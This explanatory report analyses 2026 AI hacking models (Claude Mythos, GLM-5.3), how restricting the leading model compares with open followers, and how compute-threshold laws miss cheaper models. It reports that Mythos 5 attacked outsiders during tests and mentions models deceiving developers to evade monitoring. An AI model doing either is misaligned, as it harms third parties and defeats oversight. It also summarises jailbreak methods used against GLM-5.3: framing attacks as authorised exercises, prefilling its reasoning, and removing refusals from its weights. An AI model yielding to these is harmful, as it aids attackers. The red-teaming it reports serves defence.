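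I suspect that careful fraudsters, like the offenders on the forums the IWF studied, avoid services that could identify them, while casual ones use whatever is easiest. If so, a popular voice-cloning service with weak checks could cause a sudden rise in fraud, as Grok did with sexual images, and its owner could quickly stop most of it.

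## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: a restricted first model and its open follower

X offered Grok's photo editing to anyone with an account and dealt with the harm afterwards. In April 2026, Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, only to organisations it trusted to fix software. In August, a Chinese company released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. This is the closest thing we have to a natural experiment on whether holding back the first model helps, but other companies kept releasing strong models in between, which makes the effect of the restriction harder to isolate.

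### The restricted model

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release it widely. It offered the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic gave the members $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The members were supposed to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a model as capable.

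Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the restriction was necessary and that every alternative was much worse.

Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different skills, and Anthropic's researchers were more worried about the ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into small footholds and then combine those footholds into a complete attack.

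Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and acting without supervision. Anthropic hadn't trained it on security work. Most leading developers also work on those skills, so another company could reach the same level without aiming for it.

Outside evaluators agreed that the model was a real advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute called it "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

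Mythos also needed less guidance from its user, which would help unskilled attackers most. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said it found more than earlier models did, even with worse instructions.

### Rivals on general sale

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale the same month Mythos Preview came out, and O'Reilly's *Radar trends to watch May 2026* (2026) notes that some people called it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all".

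Epoch AI thinks this was an exaggeration. Some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, not with the stronger version that Glasswing members got in April. Both models also scored too close to the maximum on several tests for the results to separate them. Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on newer, harder tests of exploit building. Still, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, and anyone could pay to use it.

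In June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, while the public could sign up for Claude Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described the differences in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to refuse offensive hacking and added a separate filter that reads each request and can cut the connection.

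Within days, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone. The two sides disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

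In June, by contrast, OpenAI made a more capable and more permissive specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI limited its most capable hacking tools to registered organisations, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, was on general sale. By August, then, attackers could already pay for a model at least as strong as Mythos Preview, though they still had to get past its safeguards.

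### The open model

On Friday 14 August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use it.

Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. That may be part of why it caught up so quickly with a model so far ahead of the trend.

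Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Their MIT licence lets people use and change them almost without restriction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the registration that Anthropic and OpenAI require for their best hacking models. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best.

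Modified versions that refused fewer requests appeared within days. So if the two weeks improved the model's refusals, that protected people only from users who didn't download a modified copy.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The company says that Glasswing had given defenders a head start over malicious users, and that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

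The main comparison used ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference is too small to mean much, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time if every attempt were independent. The attempts weren't fully independent, since each flaw was tried an average of ten times.

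Z.AI's figures compare GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, who reported them in August, noted that nobody had independently verified them.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Taking full control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench score, with credit for partial progress | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.AI |
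| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.AI |
| Confirming known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.AI |

GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched April's best model at building exploits but was well behind June's. The tie on CyberGym is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI suspects the best models are already close to the highest score the test allows.

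The second row is the best evidence that GLM-5.3 had reached a new level of capability, because earlier models such as GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of those tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero. However, four successes in 100 is a small number, and Anthropic wrote the test.

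Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. According to Kumari, the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer, with less than an hour of one researcher's attention over a day. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws to build an exploit that combined them. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's time and eight hours of the model's.

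These results show what a skilled person can do with the model. On its own, the model completed only 3 of 13 long attacks in Irregular's tests, according to Pogorelec.

Anthropic then tried to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but it cooperated in 64% of tests when the researchers described the attack as an authorised security exercise. It cooperated in 92% when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it, and in every test after they altered its weights to suppress refusals. Anthropic says none of this worked on its own safeguarded models, but customers can't alter Claude's weights, so Claude was bound to do better on that last test.

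Anthropic competes with Z.AI and was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had a commercial reason to make a free rival look dangerous. It also had a reason to present Glasswing as a success. But CAISI had independently estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models at hacking, which fits Anthropic's result. The weak safeguards are also unsurprising, since other testers found the same in GLM-5.2.

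### What 143 days achieved

Anthropic says defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Epoch AI found from public records that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April, and 262% more in May, than in an average month of 2025. The network security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

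Much of this may have been due to money rather than to Mythos Preview. Someone who spends up to $100 million searching for flaws will find many with almost any good model. Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms.

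The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of how much safer anyone was on 28 August. A flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 10,000 had been fixed on users' machines when GLM-5.3 came out. If most had been, the restriction achieved a great deal, but if only a small fraction had, Glasswing had mostly produced a list of repairs still to be made.

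Fixes can even help attackers until users install them, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed.

Glasswing also left most organisations out. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes access as limited to a few major technology companies. When Microsoft or Google fixes its own products, hundreds of millions of people benefit without ever using the model, which makes the restriction less unfair. But a hospital or small bank gets no help with any software of its own. Foreign defenders were even worse off, because the 100 or so organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June were all American. For two weeks that month, about a tenth of the whole interval, nobody could use Mythos 5 for defence.

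### Was Mythos Preview really first?

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Some security companies doubted that it was so far ahead. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, tested models on several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised and reported that even some small open ones could recognise them. Another company, Vidoc, repeated some of Anthropic's results with older models.

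If they're right, there was no first model to hold back in April, because attackers could already download one that was good enough.

However, both companies gave the models the relevant code, which a real attacker has to find first. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and a model recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless functions. The model looks perfect if we show it only the flawed function, but if we give it the whole program, it reports about 500 false alarms along with the real flaw, and someone has to check them all.

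These numbers are invented, but Mythos Preview does seem to have been better than its predecessors at telling real flaws from false ones. Both the curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare noted how few false alarms it raised. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real.

AISLE could reply that software can do the searching. A program can split the code into pieces, send each piece to a cheap model and have another model check the answers. By June AISLE claimed that its own system was already outperforming Mythos in several tests, though it sells that system and so has an interest in the claim. If the claim is true, it seriously challenges Anthropic's and means that the capability comes from a combination of tools and models, which is harder to restrict than a single model.

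Stamos took a middle position. He organised an open letter arguing that models like Mythos were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but he told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding them and did very well at writing exploits. CEPA's *The myths of Mythos* goes further and suggests that the major intelligence services have probably had similar abilities for years. If so, Mythos Preview made existing abilities cheaper.

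The answer seems to depend on the skill. Mythos Preview was probably one of several good tools for finding flaws, and some people thought followers had caught up well before August. SecureWorld claimed that GLM-5.2, Z.AI's June model, had matched it. But Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of everything else on public record at building exploits. The 143 days are therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for building exploits, but probably too long for finding flaws.

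### Black October

For seven weeks after Z.AI released the weights, nothing dramatic seemed to happen. Then, in October, serious flaws became public in such quick succession that people started to talk about "Black October".

The most important were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. They could let an attacker take over the computer that hosts a site. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that several research groups found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. One flaw was 14 years old, and somebody had noticed it in 2024 without realising how serious it was.

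The researchers reported the problem privately to the PHP developers, who planned to publish a fix on Wednesday 21 October. Dan Lorenc, who helped test the fix, first heard on the previous Friday that something was coming. That night his team gave a leading model little more than the instruction "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP", and it found the same problem.

Lorenc's team knew that PHP had something serious to find, which made the search easier, much as AISLE made it easier by supplying the code. But a rumour could give an attacker the same advantage. Amazon later reported that attacks had begun on Saturday 17 October, four days before the fix was due. It isn't clear whether the attackers had heard about the flaws or found them independently, or whether they used a model.

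The details then leaked more than six hours before the planned announcement, and Lorenc released repaired versions early. The US National Security Agency advised organisations that couldn't update immediately to take their systems offline. 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Internet Archive went offline while its staff worked overnight. They used Claude to adapt the fix to their old versions of PHP and used local models to run practice attacks on the result.

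Many other sites will be slower. In an analysis of 7.2 million popular PHP websites, 46% of those that revealed their version were running one that no longer got regular updates. The PHP developers released limited fixes for some of the old versions, but somebody still has to install them.

The PHP case fits neither simple account of where the danger lies. The flaws were discovered because leading closed models had become good enough to find them. But those models were on general sale, and their known users were defenders. No open-weight model is known to have been involved, except perhaps as one of the Internet Archive's defensive tools.

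Six months after Glasswing began, some of the most widely used software on the internet still had a critical flaw that a leading model could find from a short instruction.

By the end of October, the damage was smaller than many people had feared. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* on 29 October that testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins, including one into Anthropic's internal chat system. He didn't expect this luck to last. There were reports the same day that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because hackers might have stolen billions, though thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed.

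### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, had argued since April against what he called "open-weight fearmongering". Early in October he went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April.

His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. People feared Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.
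2. GLM-5.3 has about the same ability, and anyone has been able to download it for over a month.
3. There is little public evidence that much has changed.
4. So an open Mythos would have caused more attacks, but not a disaster.

Lambert also pointed out that people who fear open models had in effect made a prediction that could turn out to be false. People on both sides should say in advance what they expect to happen.

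The second step is mostly right for building exploits, but the third is weaker. A month is a short time for criminals to obtain the hardware, learn to use a new model and carry out attacks, and for others to discover and publicize them. Nobody logs the use of downloaded models, so we would expect a lack of public cases at first even if criminals had started to use GLM-5.3 heavily.

But the biggest gap is between the third step and the conclusion. By September, defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview and its rivals to find and fix flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the model on the same day as everyone else, before any of those flaws had been fixed. If GLM-5.3 did little harm in September, that might be because the ability was never very dangerous or because the head start worked.

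Lambert could reply that the head start was too small to explain much. Most attackers exploit flaws that already have fixes, targeting people who haven't installed those fixes, and Glasswing did little about that. Attackers in April would also have needed time to learn how to use the model. We can't say which explanation is better without knowing how many flaws defenders had fixed by 28 August.

Three weeks later, the PHP flaws had made Lambert's claim seem much harder to defend. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, he largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous and noted that he isn't a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" described a period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse.

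He still thinks a working exploit is only one part of an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for instance, the attacker would have had to get victims to visit a particular website. He also thinks open models help balance attack and defence, and the Internet Archive's experience supports this view a little.

Lambert had accused several people of exaggerating. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Wiblin responded to criticism of this in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at about half, but objected that the less impressive test results didn't capture everything that mattered. Mowshowitz had predicted that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software, and that "it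 would be chaos". Lambert considered this prediction closer to reasonable, and it looks more reasonable still after the PHP flaws, although so far the chaos has mainly affected people who run websites and other large digital services.

Other writers agreed with Lambert that Mythos wasn't the emergency but drew the opposite conclusion about open models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminals gain most from a model they can run privately. Most criminal operations depend on a lot of ordinary work, such as breaking in, staying in and spreading through a network, rather than on one difficult step such as finding an unknown flaw. A private agent could help with all of that work unobserved. On this view, the open follower is more dangerous than the restricted first model even if it is worse at everything.

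In June, Tom Uren argued in Lawfare that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer. He called the attempt to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to work on better security instead. But Glasswing was an attempt to improve security, and it needed a period in which attackers didn't have the model. A government that expects criminals to get such models eventually can still want to delay that by a few months.

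### What can we learn from one case?

Evidence about GLM-5.3 can't completely settle Lambert's claim, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April. Comparing April with August is also harder because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to the public during that time, and defenders spent an unusual amount of money.

The case gives a fairly solid estimate of how long a restriction can last. A model that was seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits had an open-weight equivalent in under five months. Anthropic could decide how to use that time, but it couldn't have made it much longer by itself because it had no control over Z.AI.

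Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during tests at Anthropic and AISI, which is strong evidence that restricting which customers can use a model doesn't contain every risk. No comparable incident is publicly known for GLM-5.3, though most of its users have no reason to look for one.

Evidence from later in the autumn is mixed. Google reported that exploits of unknown flaws jumped in August, but GLM-5.3 can't account for much of that increase because the public couldn't download the model until August 28. The attacker in Taiwan, however, relied on altered open-weight models.

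GLM-5.3 was not identified as the model that did the hacking in any of the well-documented attacks published by the end of November. This is somewhat more reassuring after three months than it was after one, and it is evidence against the prediction of an immediate catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence against a slower rise in ordinary crime, which would be harder to trace to any one model.

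## What rules on the first model catch

Anthropic decided for itself how to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also tried to make developers of the most powerful models more careful, mostly through rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. These developers have to publish information about their models and report serious accidents, and in Europe they also have to test the models. The rules usually cover the first model to reach a dangerous capability, but a cheaper model that reaches it later can fall outside them.

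### Who the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total.

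The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Freshfields points out that this can happen before training ends. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, according to its *Article 52* page.

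California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use a threshold ten times as high, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and count the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. Their definitions have no exception that would cover an unusually dangerous model below the threshold.

The three state laws put most of their duties on "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the California law, which AGORA reproduces online as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore release a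 very powerful model without publishing any risk assessment.

| Law | Compute threshold | Can it cover a smaller model? | What the developer must do by release | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Yes, if the model's capabilities or impact are high enough | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Not a fixed number of days in Articles 51 and 52 |
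| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No | Publish a report, with risk summaries if the developer is large | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No | The same, and large developers must file a statement with the state | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No | Much the same as New York | 72 hours |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this duty and the safety framework start only in 2028.

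None of the state laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing its model. The developer can publish the report on the same day as the model, so the public may get no warning. The penalties are also small for companies this size. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer pays at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue needed to qualify as a large developer.

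One detail of the state laws is well suited to follower models. Developers can ignore the risk from information only if people could already get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This is close to the pre-AI baseline described earlier. A developer above the threshold can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's open model would give the same help.

### How DeepSeek-V3 stayed below the threshold

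DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, is a follower that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek reported that the model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token. Two of them run the model (a multiplication and an addition), and about four work out how to adjust the weight. The total is therefore

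6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The estimated computation used to train DeepSeek's model is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The estimate leaves out some of the later training and any failed attempts, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's claim of about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Each chip would have had to average about 330 trillion operations a second, which is plausible for the hardware DeepSeek used.

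At the same number of operations per hour, the 31 million hours that Meta spent on its Llama model come to about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. So the law would presume high impact capabilities in Meta's model but not in an equally good model from DeepSeek.

Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's design. If the model had used all 671 billion weights for every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A model with as many active weights as DeepSeek-V3 would reach the EU's threshold after training on 45 trillion tokens, and the American one after 450 trillion. Newer models often get much more training by trial and error, which also counts towards the total, so some will cross the thresholds sooner than this suggests.

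The EU could still designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 based on its capabilities. The American states couldn't, although New York came close to covering followers. According to JD Supra, the RAISE Act as first signed also covered a model distilled from a larger one if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the 2023 price of roughly $100 million for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, $5 million would have bought about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the rule could have covered models far below the main threshold. The amended law has no such rule.

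It would have been hard to enforce anyway, because the state would have had to prove that a developer had distilled another company's model. That can be difficult, as in the disputes over DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI.

### Three ways to choose which models to cover

#### A fixed threshold

A regulator using a fixed threshold has to deal with more models every year because developers keep spending more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number would grow. They assumed that available AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, estimated how much of it would go into training models for release, and divided that among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

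The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two rows count all models released by the end of each year, while the last counts only that year's new models.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, total so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, total so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
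| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The method estimated that there were 23 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the end of 2024, and the true count was 24. It also did well for 2020 to 2023, but that is weaker evidence because Kumar and Manning used those years to build it. They count models from every country, including some that the EU would never regulate because nobody offers them there.

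The forecast for the higher threshold may be too high. In 2026 Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at "a handful" and cited a projection of about 30 by 2027. But nobody can count them exactly, because developers publish little about how they train their best models.

As the number of covered models grows, the regulator gets more work each year, but the law may not cover more of the dangerous followers. Many of the extra models will be ordinary commercial ones whose developers spent a lot on training, while an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 still isn't covered.

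#### A threshold that moves with the leader

A regulator could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. This rule would continue to cover about 15 new models a year, whereas the fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be adding about 48 a year by 2028.

The regulator would lose sight of followers sooner, however. Suppose the largest model so far is the first to reach some dangerous capability. The compute needed to match it then falls by a factor of *g* each year, while the compute behind the largest model grows by a factor of *L*. A follower that uses no more compute than it needs drops out of the tenfold range after

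1 / log<sub>10</sub>(*g* × *L*) years

Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year for the largest models. If *L* is 4.5 and *g* is 10, the low end of the earlier guess for followers, a threshold that rises with the largest models would cover a follower for about seven months. A fixed threshold that started at the same level would cover it for a year.

The best open models trail by about six months, so a moving threshold would cover some of them, but only narrowly. It would have missed DeepSeek-V3. The largest model in Kumar and Manning's data at that time was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A wider range, down to about a thirtieth of the largest model, would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but would mean covering 20 to 24 new models a year. That seems a fairly small burden for the improvement.

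California could end up with something like a moving threshold, because from 2027 a state department must recommend each year how to update SB 53's definitions so that they apply to models "at the frontier". The legislature acknowledged in the bill that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk too, and that the state may then need another law.

#### A test of what the model can do

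The third design applies to any model that reaches a stated capability level, however little compute it took. It is the only one of the three that could reliably cover a later model that reaches that level with less compute.

But a regulator has to look at many more models to find the dangerous ones. There seems to be no forecast of how many, but the European Commission's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, gives a rough guide. Kumar and Manning's figures for 2023 include 54 models above that level and only four above 10<sup>25</sup>. Testing all 54 would have meant at least 13 times as much work as testing those four, and the true figure was probably higher, because the database behind these figures leaves out many smaller models. People also modify models after release, so a regulator might have to test some of them again.

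The computing for one test is often cheap. AISI's ten runs of GLM-5.2 on its simulated company network cost about $460 in total. The experts who design the tests and interpret the results are the main expense, especially in biology. A regulator could save the experts' time by giving every open-weight model a short automatic test before release and having them examine only the models that do well.

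Timing is a harder problem. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it can't test the model yet. Testing the model after publishing its weights is too late.

The EU's law has a version of this design, but the comparison it uses works poorly for followers. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission judges whether a model matches or exceeds "the most advanced models". A follower that reaches the level of last spring's leader may be able to do everything that people feared then and still be well behind the most advanced models. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would be a better test for followers, and the Commission has enough discretion to use one.

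### Is compute a good first filter?

In the best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue for using a threshold as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would then base the developer's obligations on tests and risk assessments. Compute suits the first step because it is easy to measure and known early. They want capability tests to supplement the threshold, not replace it.

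The AI researcher Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluding that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Defenders can reply that a filter doesn't need to measure risk accurately. If a huge model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost some time and money on unnecessary tests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that thresholds are imprecise and still favours them as a simple way to select models for closer attention.

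This reply deals only with harmless models above the threshold, not with dangerous models below it, which nobody examines. Followers are likely to be in that second group. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three ways a capable model can end up below the threshold: distillation, extra compute each time someone uses the model, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

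Fine-tuning is a particular problem for open-weight models. Under the EU's guidelines, people who modify a model generally become responsible for it as a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who publishes a version that can be used for crime would normally escape this responsibility.

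Spending more compute on each answer is even harder to regulate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that users could do this to make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. A law could count this compute too, but it would then cover the same model for one customer and not for another. The gains are limited, though. According to the paper, a model as good as GPT-4 probably could not use most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times as much.

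Another reply to Hooker is that governments can change the threshold. The EU's law requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

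It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Tens of models will soon be above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is a reason to raise it so that the Commission can concentrate on the leading models. But each FLOP yields more capability every year, which is a reason to lower it, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. No single threshold can keep the list of covered models short and also catch the followers as they become more capable.

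The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments can use computing power to regulate AI but predicts that progress in hardware and software will weaken many such rules over time. Heim and Koessler seem right that compute is the most practical way to identify the next leading model before it exists. Hooker's objection is much stronger against laws that use compute alone, as those of the American states do. The EU's law, which also uses capability as a criterion, is better designed for the cheaper models that follow, provided the Commission designates some of them.

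### What the rules still provide once followers arrive

Even if a law covers only the first model, other people can use what its developer has to disclose. A large developer in California must summarise which catastrophic risks it assessed and what it found. If it finds that its model is good at building exploits, testers know to check the next open model for the same ability. They can also use the same test, as Anthropic did when it ran ExploitBench on both Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. But the developer can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, so the published summary may be too vague for anyone to repeat the assessment.

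The state laws also cover some of what happens before release. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement could have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before a model goes on the market.

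Incident reports are probably less useful than they sound, because the states define a serious incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently did nothing on that scale. It might have counted under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's three break-ins would probably not have counted either. Other developers could learn most easily from accidents like these, since nobody has died yet.

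The reports may also reach the public too late. They are confidential, and the states publish only anonymous annual summaries. New York's first summary is due in January 2028, so the public might wait almost a year to read about an incident from February 2027. By then, an open model with the same ability would probably have been available for months. Officials can pass a report to other parts of government much sooner, and they will largely determine whether anyone outside government gets a useful warning.

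If a follower below the threshold then causes a similar incident, California and Illinois encourage but don't require its developer to report it.

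## Developers beyond the reach of the rules

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea can prosecute the attacker if it finds them, but it has little power to make DeepSeek test its next model and no way to recall the copies of this one.

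A government can usually regulate a company only if the company has staff, property or customers in its territory. A California rule that makes OpenAI more careful therefore has no effect on a developer in Beijing that does no business in California.

### Who the followers are and which laws apply to them

Five of the six main followers are Chinese: Z.AI, Moonshot and Xiaomi in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou. The sixth, Mistral, is in Paris. All six publish weights, so they have users nearly everywhere.

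Many of those users are American companies. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The delivery company DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi for some internal tasks. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines.

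| Rules | The five Chinese developers | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | Cover services they offer to the public in mainland China | Cover it only if it offers a service there |
| EU AI Act | Covers models they offer in the EU | Covers it at home |
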